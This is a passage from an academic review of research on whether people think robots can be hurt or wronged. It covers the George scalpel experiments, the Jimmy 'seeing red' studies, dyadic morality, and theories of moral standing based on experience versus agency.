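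Clark and Fischer respond that ratings of a robot's mind are often metaphorical. People will say how much a huggable pillow has "a mind of its own", but would say no if asked whether it literally has one. They also criticize the 2007 survey of mind perception for calling the robot Kismet "he" and describing what the character does. They are not surprised that respondents credited that character with agency. But respondents rated Kismet very low for Experience. If they had been rating the character, they should have given it some feelings too.

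Eng, Chi and Gray, one of whom had worked on that survey, argue that people treat robots as real social beings when they meet them face to face. They compare this to a haunted house, where visitors know that the werewolves are actors but still scream when one chases them. Clark and Fischer answer that even if people see a robot as a real social being, it isn't one. This misses the point, because the disagreement is about how people think of robots rather than what robots are. In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) make this distinction and say that Clark and Fischer move between the two claims. A robot could be a depiction even if some people mistook it for a real social being.

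Caruana and Cross suggest that people may have false beliefs about robots. A puppet's strings and a ventriloquist are visible, but the people responsible for a robot's behaviour are usually out of sight. This is a serious problem for Clark and Fischer's account of the Robovie study, because most of the children rejected the idea that a person was controlling the robot. A child who thinks Robovie decided to protest may also believe, rather than pretend, that the machine itself was hurt. Clark and Fischer accept that some people understand robots better than others and that children take years to understand depictions fully, but the more people misunderstand robots, the fewer people their theory applies to.

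The comparison with puppets may also come less naturally now than it did in 2023. When Malle and Zhao predicted that future robots would really do what current ones only depict, Clark and Fischer were sceptical. They recalled that around 1970 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that people would be able to talk with computers within 10 to 20 years. They said that no such computer existed yet. People now have long conversations with chatbots, and nobody writes the replies in advance. If a chatbot replies that a remark hurt its feelings, it is harder to identify someone who chose those words the way a puppeteer chooses a puppet's.

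Bartneck complains that the theory has so many parts that researchers may never be able to test it. Clark and Fischer's remark about the pillow suggests a simple test of the part that matters here. Researchers could ask people who have watched a robot being left out whether it was literally hurt, and whether the players literally treated it unfairly. If both claims belong to the pretence, people should withdraw both. If they withdraw only the claim that it was hurt, they mean the charge of unfairness seriously and don't base it on the robot's feelings. If they stand by both, they are at least no longer speaking within the pretence.

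## George the robot: how wrong the harm is and how much the robot feels

On the suffering reading, people call a robot's treatment wrong because they think it is hurt. The theory of dyadic morality suggests that people often see something wrong first and then assume that someone must have suffered. Psychologists have tested this with short stories about a robot called George, measuring separately how wrong people think it is to harm the robot and how much they think it can feel.

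### How a wrong can supply its own victim

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that people understand wrongs by comparing them with a template, much as they picture a typical dog with fur and a bark, although some dogs have no fur or don't bark. The template is a dyad, or pair, of minds, with an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. When a wrong seems to have no victim, people tend to infer one, which the theory calls dyadic completion. They also do the reverse, looking for someone to blame when they see suffering. In medieval France, for example, a court tried and hanged a pig found next to a dead child.

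The theory also predicts moral typecasting, a tendency to see others as either agents or patients but not both. People think that heroes and villains feel less pain from an injury, for example, and they find it hard to blame someone they see as a victim. A robot victim should therefore seem more able to feel, and a robot that harms someone should seem more able to plan and intend. The prediction about harmful robots has not been well supported. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), Swiderska and Küster found that people dehumanized such robots instead of seeing their minds as more humanlike.

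The theory's account of norms suggests why the suffering reading might replace the norm reading. Gray and colleagues point out that a child who wears pajamas to school breaks a norm and probably feels terrible, but nobody thinks she has acted immorally. On their view, breaking a norm becomes immoral when someone intentionally causes suffering.

Some people condemn acts that they agree harmed nobody, such as consensual incest with contraception. Gray and colleagues reply that these people may still perceive harm intuitively, just as people standing on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon feel afraid although they know they are safe. Similarly, a spectator could react as if the robot were hurt while denying that it can be. This makes the theory hard to refute with a questionnaire, but it also means the theory doesn't imply that people who condemn the robot's treatment believe it can be hurt.

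### Harm that adds a mind

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, reported four experiments on victims without consciousness: a patient in a vegetative state, a robot and a corpse. People attributed more mind to these victims when someone intentionally harmed them. In Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*, Ward explains this by saying that people sense a wrong, "so someone must be there to receive that wrong".

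A fifth experiment found the opposite for conscious victims. People who read that Sharon's boss physically abused her thought she was less able to feel pain than did people who read about her without the abuse. Harm therefore seems to make people attribute more mind to a victim they see as having little, and less to one they see as having plenty. The limits of the rating scales may explain part of this, since ratings that start near one end have little room to move except toward the other.

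The story in these experiments described the robot, George, as having "surprising emotional capabilities", including detecting and showing several emotions. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that this had made the effect larger, because it gave readers some reason to think George could suffer.

### Two versions of George

Wieringa and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. Each participant read one of four stories about George, a complex social robot capable of several thousand movements. Half of the participants read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear, and half read that it had no emotional abilities. In each story, a man called Dr. Richardson either regularly oiled George's circuits or regularly stabbed a scalpel into its sensors.

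Participants rated Richardson's behaviour from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). They also rated how much they agreed that George was capable of feeling pain, again from 1 to 7, and answered other questions about George's mind and Richardson's character.

The table shows how much each change to the story affected the answers, measured as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for, leaving aside variation due to other factors. Each cell gives the value for Experiment 1, then Experiment 2.

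| Change to the story | Effect on judged wrongness | Effect on perceived capacity for pain |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson stabs George instead of oiling it | 0.55 and 0.49 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| George has emotional abilities | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.08 and 0.14 |

The stabbing received average ratings of 2.33 and 2.72, well on the wrong side of the scale, while the oiling received 5.14 and 5.15. Part of this gap exists because people approved of the oiling, and Wieringa and colleagues recommend that future studies add a version in which Richardson does nothing to the robot. These are the average pain ratings:

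| Story | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional George, stabbed | 2.95 | 2.73 |
| Emotional George, oiled | 2.61 | 2.14 |
| Unemotional George, stabbed | 2.09 | 1.57 |
| Unemotional George, oiled | 1.84 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the pain ratings, as dyadic morality predicts, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 points. None of the averages came close to 4, the middle of the scale. Some of the increase may come from the wording. The stabbing story mentions George's sensors and the oiling story mentions its circuits, and a robot with sensors is a better candidate for feeling pain.

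In Experiment 1, Richardson was George's caretaker and stabbed it because he envied its creator, so readers might have seen the creator as the real victim. Experiment 2 removed this possibility by making Richardson the creator. He was bored with maintaining George and knew he was harming it. Readers still thought the stabbing was wrong, so most of the condemnation in Experiment 1 was probably not about the offence to the creator.

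### Does the condemnation depend on pain?

Harm had a huge effect on how wrong readers judged the act to be and a tiny one on how much they thought George could feel pain. This difference doesn't show that pain wasn't why they condemned the stabbing, because readers were asked whether George *could* feel pain, and stabbing something doesn't give it that ability. If Richardson had stabbed a person, readers would have condemned him far more than for a kind act, and pain would have been one of their main reasons. They would still have given the person the same high rating for capacity to feel pain in both stories.

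The effect of George's emotional abilities is better evidence. If people condemned the stabbing because they thought it hurt, they should have condemned it more when George seemed more capable of pain. Giving George emotional abilities raised ratings of the stabbed robot's pain by 0.86 points in Experiment 1 and 1.16 in Experiment 2, but had no detectable effect on how wrong people judged the stabbing to be.

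However, the 0.001 in the table is an average over the stabbing and the oiling. If emotional abilities made stabbing look worse and oiling look better, the two changes would cancel out. There are signs of a small effect like this. The averages were in the expected direction in both experiments, though the test for the pattern narrowly missed the usual significance threshold each time (p = 0.079 and 0.082). Two such results are better evidence than one, but a Bayesian analysis favoured models without the pattern. The published statistics imply that emotional abilities made the stabbing look worse by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so perceived pain may have contributed to the condemnation but was probably not the main reason for it.

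People seem to pay more attention to a machine's abilities when they can compare several machines. In *Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, 1,163 people each judged about 26 descriptions of artificial entities, and all 11 features that varied affected how wrong they thought it was to harm the entity. Wieringa's participants read about just one robot, so a reader told only about the unemotional George may never consider whether a more emotional robot would deserve better. Reading about emotions may also have less effect than witnessing them. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, participants in Wieringa's later experiments felt guiltier about shaking a robot when it made crying sounds.

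### A minority who thought George could feel pain

A low average rating can include a minority who firmly believe the robot feels pain. The largest increase in pain ratings after the stabbing was 0.59 points, for the emotional George in Experiment 2. That increase could mean that everyone moved up by about half a point, or that one reader in ten went from complete denial to complete belief. Wieringa and colleagues report that fewer people chose "strongly disagree" after reading about the stabbing, but this doesn't show how far those people moved. Answers about the emotional George became more spread out in Experiment 2 (the standard deviation rose from 1.45 to 1.82), as we would expect if a few people had changed their minds a lot, but they became slightly less spread out in Experiment 1 (from 1.66 to 1.54).

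The averages and standard deviations also imply that, in Experiment 2, between 6% and 38% of the readers who learned that Richardson had stabbed the emotional George agreed at least slightly that it could feel pain. For the unemotional George, the range is 1% to 11%. These readers may have condemned the stabbing because they thought George could feel pain.

But too few readers agreed that George could feel pain to account for all the condemnation. In Experiment 1, by the same kind of calculation, at least 61% of those who read about the stabbing thought it was wrong, while at most 27% agreed that George could feel pain. So at least a third must have condemned the stabbing without agreeing that he could. In Experiment 2, the minimum is about a quarter. These minimums assume the combination of answers that most favours the view that people condemn harm to a robot because they think it suffers,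 so the true shares are probably higher. Some of these readers, like some of the children asked about Robovie, may have been unsure whether George could feel pain and condemned the stabbing in case it hurt.

Wieringa and colleagues have made their data public, so it would be easy to check whether the readers who gave George the highest pain ratings also condemned the stabbing most strongly. Looking only at those who chose "strongly disagree" for pain would be even more informative. If they thought the stabbing was nearly as wrong as other readers did, it would be hard to argue that the condemnation depended on believing George felt pain.

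### Does harm also make George seem less like a person?

Dyadic morality predicts that harming George will make people attribute more mind to him in general, not only more pain. Ward and colleagues had found this, but in both of Wieringa's experiments George's overall mind rating hardly changed. For the unemotional George in Experiment 1, the rating was 2.51 whether Richardson stabbed the robot or oiled it.

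Wieringa and colleagues used mediation analysis to divide the effect of harm on ratings of George's mind into an indirect effect through perceived pain and a direct effect. In Experiment 1, harm raised the pain rating by about 0.3 points, and each additional point of pain went with a little over 0.4 points on the mind rating. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.13. Among readers with equal pain ratings, those who had read about the stabbing rated George's mind 0.18 points lower, which is the direct effect. The total effect is therefore 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05. In Experiment 2, it is 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01. Neither total differs reliably from zero.

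The researchers conclude that people may humanize and dehumanize a robot at the same time, and they offer three explanations. First, readers may play down the victim's mind to make the harm seem more acceptable, as people do with animals they eat. *From Fiction to Friction* (Ouellette, 2025) found that people were more aggressive towards food delivery robots that were presented in a dehumanizing way, so denying a robot humanlike qualities does seem to make harming it easier. But Wieringa's readers hadn't harmed George and mostly condemned the man who had, so they had little to justify.

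Second, readers may at first have felt that George was hurt, then reminded themselves that it was a robot. In earlier research, people saw fewer victims in apparently harmless offences when they had time to think than when they had to answer quickly. Researchers could test this explanation by making some readers rate George under time pressure.

Third, a robot with emotions may make people uneasy, and denying that it has a mind may reduce the unease. If so, harm should lower the mind ratings of the emotional George more than those of the unemotional one. The averages in Experiment 2 point in this direction. Harm lowered the emotional George's rating from 3.58 to 3.39 and raised the unemotional George's from 2.00 to 2.17, but these differences are too small to rely on. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2023) examined whether seeing someone harm a robot makes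 people less hostile to advanced machine minds. According to Wieringa and colleagues, that study also found opposing direct and indirect effects, in its case on how much people liked the robot.

A simpler explanation is that harm raised only the pain rating. Suppose a reader would give George a 2 for both pain and mind after the oiling story, but a 3 for pain and still a 2 for mind after the stabbing story. If she reads about the stabbing, the analysis compares her with readers of the oiling story who gave George a 3 for pain. Those readers generally think robots have more mental abilities, so they might also give it a 3 for mind. The stabbing then seems to have lowered her opinion of George's mind, although her opinion hasn't changed. If most readers responded as she did, the direct and indirect effects would almost exactly cancel out, as they do in both experiments.

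If this explanation is right, the results are no evidence that readers dehumanized George, but they are also weaker evidence for dyadic completion. A reader who had come to see George as a suffering victim should have thought it more capable of fear as well as pain. If only her pain rating rises, she may mean little more by "pain" than that George's sensors can register damage.

### Judging the man with the scalpel

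People may condemn Richardson mainly because of what the stabbing reveals about him. Wieringa and colleagues had participants rate him on 16 statements about how much he helps other people and shares their feelings. Readers of the stabbing story rated him much less helpful and caring than readers of the oiling story did (partial eta squared 0.36 and 0.22). They apparently inferred how he treats people from how he treated the robot.

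In Experiment 2, the published averages imply that Richardson scored about 2.5 out of 5 for stabbing George, whether or not George had emotional abilities such as showing fear. We would expect this if readers judged Richardson's character by his willingness to stab George rather than by how much they thought George suffered. George's abilities did matter when Richardson was kind. He scored 3.40 for oiling the emotional robot and 3.06 for oiling the unemotional one.

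Psychologists have long debated whether moral judgments are mainly about acts or about the people who commit them. In *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) write that judgments about mental states affect moral judgment most directly through the wrongdoer's mind, which is also the best-studied route, although the victim's capacity to suffer matters too. Gray and colleagues cite research in which people judged a man who beat a cat more harshly than one who beat his wife, presumably because they thought cruelty to a cat showed an especially bad character. They reply that we can judge someone's character only by working out what he intends, so mind perception is still essential. But this argument only requires people to see a mind in the wrongdoer, so it doesn't show that they see one in the robot.

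Readers learn that Richardson acts out of envy or boredom, which makes his character easy to judge. They might think just as badly of a man who repeatedly stabbed a colleague's car for the same reasons. Wieringa and colleagues also suggest that people may simply dislike harmful actions. The players who leave a robot out of a ball game usually have no stated motive, so onlookers have less reason to think badly of them. This might help explain why only some experiments found that onlookers blamed the excluder.

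### A burned face and a taser

In a story about a stabbing, readers learn about the damage and the intention to cause it at the same time. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) separated the two by showing 253 people a picture of a computer-generated face, either robotic or human. Half of the faces had a burn on one side. A hand was either pointing a taser at the face or offering it a flower.

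The burn made people think the face was more capable of pain (partial eta squared 0.04) but did not reliably change how wrong they thought the person's action was. The choice of taser or flower had a large effect on judged wrongness (0.25) but no detectable effect on how capable of pain the face seemed. So different features again affected the two judgments.

The taser didn't raise the pain ratings, which partly contradicts dyadic completion, the idea that a hostile act leads people to imagine a victim who can feel. Küster and Swiderska point out that the flower picture also showed a moral act with a recipient, so both pictures may have prompted people to see a mind. The pictures also don't show who caused the burn, and the taser hasn't fired. The burn may have raised the pain ratings because burned skin suggests flesh, even on a robot's face.

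Unlike Wieringa's experiments, this one included a human target. On a 7-point scale from wrong to right, participants rated pointing a taser at the human 2.29 on average and pointing it at the robot 3.63, close to the middle. They rated offering a flower 5.07 for the human and 4.35 for the robot. The difference in ratings between the hostile and the kind act was about four times as large for the human.

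If people judged only how hostile the gesture was, it shouldn't have mattered whether its target was a human or a robot. Even if condemnation is mainly about character, and it takes a worse person to threaten a human than a robot, that is presumably because a human has more to lose, so the victim still matters. People rated the human as far more capable of pain than the robot, so the gap in condemnation is also what we would expect if feelings matter. It doesn't prove that they do, because people may think humans deserve better treatment for many other reasons.

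### When someone helps the robot

Dyadic morality should apply to good deeds as well as bad ones, with a beneficiary who feels pleasure instead of a victim who feels pain. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot had broken down. In some versions of the story, the participant either repaired the robot or moved it to the next room. In others, the participant watched the relative do it.

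People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it was more capable of pleasure than people who imagined only moving it. They also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. People who imagined watching a relative repair the robot showed no such effect on perceived pleasure (p = 0.872). If the ratings rose only because a working robot seems more capable than a broken one, they should have risen for the observers too.

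Tanibe and colleagues expected a stronger effect for helpers, because people pay more attention to their own intentions than to someone else's. Helpers might also become attached to something they have worked on, or like to think that their effort pleased someone. In the ball games, participants who threw extra balls to an ignored player were also helping, so their throws may have made the player seem more capable of feeling. People who only watched a game had no such reason to change their view of the robot. But the difference between helpers and observers in Tanibe's study was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each of the four versions of the story had only about 32 readers.

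## Jimmy the robot: which mental states people grant a machine

Wieringa and colleagues asked whether a robot could feel pain, and Tanibe and colleagues asked about pleasure. But a robot left out of a game would be more likely to have hurt feelings than to feel either of these, and people who deny that a robot has one mental state may still grant it another. Philosophers who run experiments on everyday ideas about the mind have compared several such states, often using a fictional robot called Jimmy.

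### Seeing red and feeling pain

Philosophers usually class both seeing a colour and feeling a pain as phenomenally conscious states, which means that there is something it is like to be in them. Many also think this is obvious to everyone. If it is, people who believe that a robot has no conscious experience should deny both that it sees red and that it feels pain.

Sytsma and Machery (2010), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tested this with 372 philosophers, including anyone completing a philosophy degree, and 231 other people. Each participant read about either Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and two arms, or Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes the stories. Jimmy or Timmy had to find a red box among boxes of three colours and put it in front of a door. In one version, he succeeded.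 In the other, the box gave him an electric shock and he didn't try to move it again. The questions were "Did Jimmy see red?" and "Did Jimmy feel pain?", and people answered from 1 (clearly no) through 4 (not sure) to 7 (clearly yes). These are the average answers:

| Question | Philosophers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Did Jimmy see red? | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| Did Jimmy feel pain? | 2.02 | 2.54 |
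| Did Timmy see red? | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Did Timmy feel pain? | 6.44 | 6.15 |

Philosophers tended to deny that Jimmy saw red or felt pain, though they were less sure about seeing red. Non-philosophers thought that Jimmy saw red but didn't feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't group seeing and feeling pain together as conscious experience.

The answers about pain matter more for an excluded robot. Jimmy got a shock and then avoided the box, as a person in pain would. Timmy did the same, and people were confident that the shock hurt him. So most people need more than avoidance before they will say that a robot felt pain. If they think about hurt feelings the same way, a robot that protests and rolls away from the game won't convince them either.

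However, at least six of the 59 non-philosophers who answered the question about Jimmy's pain must have chosen a number above the midpoint, because the answers varied so much (a standard deviation of 1.99).

### Whether the state feels good or bad

Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people judge whether a robot can have a mental state by whether the state has valence, meaning that it is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it. People will say that a robot sees red, because seeing red is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but they won't say that it feels pain, because pain is unpleasant. Hurt feelings are always unpleasant, so on this account spectators should agree that the robot saw the ball go elsewhere but deny that this hurt its feelings.

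Of the states in these experiments, anger is the closest to hurt feelings. In a second study, 35 non-philosophers rated whether Jimmy felt anger, and their average was 3.06, compared with 5.84 for Timmy. The valence account predicts this. But another group gave Jimmy an average of only 3.89 for smelling a banana, and the study found no reliable difference between the smell and anger ratings.

Most people find the smell of bananas pleasant, which could explain the low rating. Sytsma and Machery therefore ran a third study, in which students rated whether Jimmy smelled banana (4.11), vomit (4.15) or isoamyl acetate (5.31). Most people can't tell from the name isoamyl acetate how pleasant the chemical smells. Its higher rating fits the valence account, but students may also have thought of Jimmy as a gas detector, and people expect machines to detect gas.

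Sytsma later gave up the valence account and proposed, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, that people think of colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. On this account, people say Jimmy sees red because the box is red, but they don't say it feels pain because there is no pain in its metal arm to feel. Many people accept that a pain can exist without being felt. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that 70% of participants in one experiment said a wounded soldier who feels nothing during a battle has pain but doesn't feel it.

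If Sytsma's newer account is right, we can learn little about hurt feelings from people's denials that robots feel pain. People don't think of hurt feelings as located in a body part, and Reuter notes that both experts and laypeople regard emotions as mental states. Someone could think that Jimmy's lack of flesh kept it from feeling the shock, yet have no view on whether a robot can mind being left out. The anger rating would then be a better guide than the pain rating to whether people think a robot's feelings can be hurt. It was also low, although at least six of the 35 people must have answered above the midpoint.

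### The right body or the right function

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) argued that people treat felt states as a separate class of mental states and grant them only to things with the right kind of body. Their main examples were corporations, which can plan and decide but have no body. Reuter reports that on a scale from 1 (sounds weird) to 7 (sounds natural), participants gave "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" an average of 6.1 and "Acme Corporation feels regret" an average of 2.8. If people think about robots the same way, "the robot resents the players' decision" should sound fine and "the robot feels hurt" should sound wrong.

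But the sentence with the higher rating also mentions what the company regrets. Adam Arico tested the two differences separately by asking people about McDonald's being "upset" or "feeling upset", with or without the words "about the court's ruling". The word "feeling" made no difference, but including the reason made the sentences sound more natural. In surveys about excluded robots, "How upset was the robot about being left out?" may therefore get higher ratings than "How upset was the robot?" because it includes a reason, even if nobody thinks that the robot felt more.

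Corporations also behave very differently from people, so it is hard to know whether their lack of a body explains the ratings. Bryce Huebner (2010) avoided this problem by describing a human or a robot that acted just like a person and had either a human brain or a computer processor. Knobe writes in Scientific American that participants were willing to say that the robot "believes that triangles have three sides" but not that it "feels happy when it gets what it wants".

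The second half of this summary is a little too strong. For the robot with a processor, the 28 answers about happiness did not differ reliably from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither. Answers about pain were also divided when Huebner mixed bodies and brains. Eleven of 25 people agreed that a human with a processor could feel pain, and nine of 23 agreed about a robot with a human brain. People clearly attributed pain only to the ordinary human, so neither a human body nor a human brain was enough by itself to produce clear agreement.

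Huebner's results suggest that people would disagree about whether an excluded robot has hurt feelings, at least if it behaved exactly like a person. Jimmy only moves boxes, which may be why people were more confident that it felt nothing.

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan (2013) argue that people ascribe feelings according to function and don't require a biological body. In *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, Phelan explains that a mental state's function consists of what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it affects other mental states. A slight, for example, causes hurt feelings, which lead a person to withdraw and make it harder to trust whoever was responsible. According to Phelan, people are quite willing to ascribe feelings to robots when the description brings the right functions to mind. He and Buckwalter found that people were as willing to ascribe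 happiness and anger to a ghost as to a living man.

The ghost is a problem for the view that feelings require a body. But most people think of a ghost as someone who has died, so they may assume that he kept the feelings he had when he was alive. That assumption doesn't apply to a robot, which has no earlier life.

If Buckwalter and Phelan are right, the feelings people ascribe to a robot should depend heavily on what it is for. People should ascribe hurt feelings to a robot that seeks company and avoids those who have ignored it, but not to an identical-looking robot built only to return balls. Wieringa's experiments give this some support, since George's emotional abilities slightly raised ratings of his capacity for pain. Buckwalter and Phelan could reply that the story described only part of what emotions do. Readers did not learn, for instance, whether fear changed George's plans.

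Sytsma describes a fourth explanation, from Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols. When a thing has a face, behaves responsively or moves in a distinctive way, people are quickly inclined to ascribe all sorts of mental states to it, including pain. Slower thought can overrule this impression, especially since it is "effectively a platitude in our culture" that robots cannot feel. On this view, spectators might immediately sense that the excluded robot minds being left out, then deny it when a researcher asks.

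Sytsma and Machery looked for signs of such overruling. People's scores on a test of how likely they are to question their first answer were unrelated to whether they said that Jimmy saw blue. Most people also said that Jimmy saw blue when the story was in barely legible print, which is supposed to make readers think harder. But these checks concerned only sight, so they don't show whether people would be more willing to say that a robot was hurt if they had to answer immediately.

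### Body, heart and mind

Gray and colleagues (2007) asked each survey respondent to compare many characters on a single capacity, which shows how people think beings differ from one another. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) instead asked each participant about a wide range of capacities in a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, so their results show which capacities people expect to find together.

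According to Reuter's summary of the results, the capacities fell into three groups. The *body* group included hunger, pain and fear. The *heart* group consisted of states with a social side, such as feeling embarrassed, proud or disrespected. The *mind* group included seeing, remembering and making choices.

Hurt feelings would presumably belong to the heart group, because they depend on how other people treat you. If so, we can't infer from ratings of a robot's capacity for pain whether people think it can have hurt feelings. Someone might believe that a robot can't feel a burn but can feel slighted.

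People mostly credit robots with capacities from the mind group. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025), a review that draws on the studies by Gray, Weisman and Malle, reports that people may think robots and on-screen characters can choose, recognize others and remember, but typically don't think they have experiences of their own. Jimmy's ratings fit this pattern, since seeing belongs to the mind group and pain to the body group. So a spectator could believe that the robot saw the others keep the ball, remembered who had ignored it and chose to leave, without believing that it felt disrespected.

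The heart group includes *feeling* disrespected, but someone can *be* disrespected without feeling it. The hostess in Banks's survey who left the robot Ray out of her count may have disrespected Ray even if Ray cannot feel disrespected. That would be enough for the standing reading but not for the suffering reading.

The groups that researchers find depend partly on which capacities they ask about. A survey that includes hardly any social emotions, for example, would be unlikely to reveal a heart group. Malle (2019) provides a useful check because he used a much longer list of capacities and put every question in the same form, "Is the agent capable of X?" He also found three groups, which Reuter considers roughly equivalent to body, heart and mind.

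### Two meanings of "hurt"

A spectator who says the exclusion hurt the robot might mean "hurt" in a functional sense, that being left out put the robot into a state that makes it object, withdraw and avoid the two players in future. Or they might mean it in a felt sense, that being left out was unpleasant for the robot. *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2025) draws a similar distinction between pain and nociception, a reflex response to an unpleasant stimulus. Both senses usually apply when a person is hurt, so we rarely need to say which one we mean.

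People may mean different things when they talk about a robot's mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, lists several attitudes they could take, including realism, reductionism, fictionalism and agnosticism. A realist who says the robot was hurt means that it really was in that mental state. A reductionist might mean only that something changed in its machinery, and a fictionalist would be talking about a character, as in Clark and Fischer's theory.

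Critics of the Jimmy experiments pointed out that "see" is ambiguous too. "Jimmy saw red" could mean that Jimmy had a visual experience or only that it could tell red from other colours. Fiala and colleagues tested this by letting participants choose every statement that seemed right from a list that included "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 28% said that Jimmy saw green. But only 57% said that Timmy saw green, even though he obviously did, so the list was probably flawed.

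Sytsma repeated the experiment four times with improved lists of statements. The share who chose "saw" for Jimmy was 42% in the first version and just over half after Sytsma made the statements more alike. It rose again when he moved "saw" to the top, and once more when he removed "detected". So even when people could say that Jimmy detected the box, they often said that it saw the box as well. They may still have meant "saw" in the functional sense, since the instructions didn't limit them to one description.

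Adding the word "feel" doesn't solve the problem for emotions. Sytsma and Machery got the same answers when they asked whether Jimmy "was angry" as when they asked whether it "felt anger". But Díaz and Reuter studied everyday language and found that people distinguish between being angry and feeling angry. Perhaps people ignore the distinction when they answer a survey, or perhaps most participants thought Jimmy wasn't angry in either sense.

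The word "experience" isn't a reliable alternative. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) found that people were about as willing to say that Jimmy experienced red as that it saw red. But Sytsma and Machery had pointed out that in ordinary English "an experience" often just means a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods.

Researchers could separate the two senses of "hurt" by asking about a change that affects only one of them. They could put this question to people who have said that the exclusion hurt the robot:

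"Suppose an engineer could stop the robot from finding it unpleasant to be left out, without changing anything it says or does. Would that make the robot any better off?"

Participants who think the robot felt bad should say yes, while those who had only the functional sense in mind should say no, because they never thought there was any unpleasantness to remove. Researchers should offer a third answer for people who think the change is impossible, as a strict functionalist would if the robot's inner workings also had to stay the same. They could then ask whether leaving the robot out would still be unfair after the change. To check that participants understand the question, researchers could ask it about a person who takes a drug with the same effect.

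The engineer question might introduce a distinction that people had never made. Wyrwa raises a similar objection to an experiment by Peressini, in which participants first learned what counted as an "experiencer" and then applied the term. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people to explain in their own words what they meant by "hurt" before showing them the engineer question.

Wyrwa also argues that experiments with only a few mental states can't tell us whether ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. That would require testing the whole range of conscious states, along with mental states that aren't conscious. But he accepts that the existing experiments are informative about how people ascribe mental states, which is enough to interpret what people say about an excluded robot.

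### A second source of moral standing

People might think a robot can be wronged even if they deny that it can feel. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue that judgments about moral standing depend on two independent cues. One is the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and the other, which they call Agency, is the complexity of a being's thought and way of life. They suggest that these two cues explain why some philosophers base moral standing on the capacity to suffer and others on more complex mental abilities.

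Sytsma describes one of a series of experiments, in which some participants read that Jimmy had a face with changing expressions on a screen. With or without the face, people tended to say that Jimmy saw blue and to deny that it felt pain. If moral standing depended only on feeling, making a robot look more expressive would do little to protect it. But if Agency also counts, a robot could gain standing by planning, communicating or pursuing projects of its own.

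On the two-source view, someone can hold the standing reading without believing that the robot suffers or even can suffer. This fits the ratings collected by Ladak and colleagues, in which perceived agency helped predict moral concern for AI systems, though less than perceived experience did. It also fits Reinecke and colleagues' study, in which adults judged mistreating a robot more harshly than mistreating a toy bear but did not think that the robot felt more.

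One objection is that people may treat agency as a sign of feeling rather than as a separate reason for concern. Someone who sees a robot plan and communicate might suspect that it feels something, and object to its exclusion for that reason. Ladak and colleagues accounted for perceived experience when they estimated the weight of agency, but a few survey questions can't measure such suspicions perfectly. If the questions missed some of what participants believed about feeling, the estimate could overstate the weight of agency. A better test would use only people who firmly deny that the robot feels anything, and vary how well it can plan. If they object more strongly when the better planner is mistreated, agency matters apart from any belief that the robot feels.

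People may also grant a robot little protection even when it has both feeling and agency. In an unpublished experiment, Huebner and Prinz told participants that a scientist had switched off an android and erased its program without asking permission. The android looked and behaved like an ordinary human. In one version it could feel pain, and in the other it had hopes, fears and other emotions. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), ratings averaged only 3.10 and 3.21.

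These ratings are surprising on any view that bases moral standing on experience, agency or both. Participants may not have fully accepted that the android could feel, because a story can't make readers believe something they think is impossible. They may also have assumed that switching it off was painless or that the scientist owned it. In any case, the experiment shows that we can't use the mental abilities in a robot's description to infer how much protection people will grant it.

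Moral philosophers also disagree about whether a being that can't suffer can have moral standing. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes a morality of humanity from a morality of respect, which requires us to recognize rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even when they choose badly. Mogensen asks whether a being's autonomy could merit respect even if nothing could be good or bad for it. If a robot were such a being, we could wrong it by controlling it, even though we couldn't make it suffer.

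This kind of respect explains some complaints about robots better than others. It could explain why it seems unfair to drive Ray away from a free power outlet, since that interferes with something Ray has chosen to do. It is less clear that two people interfere with a robot when they play catch without it, and respect for autonomy normally also includes letting the players choose their playmates. A spectator who bases the robot's claim on its agency would need a further fact about the game, such as that the players had invited the robot to join.

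## What people give up to spare or reward a machine

People give up nothing by saying that a robot can be hurt. If they believe it, we would expect some of them to give up money, time or something else they value to spare the robot, and to give up more when they think it feels more. Extra throws to an excluded player don't test this because the thrower gives up nothing, and undoing the unequal split of stickers took a prize from another child, not from the participant.

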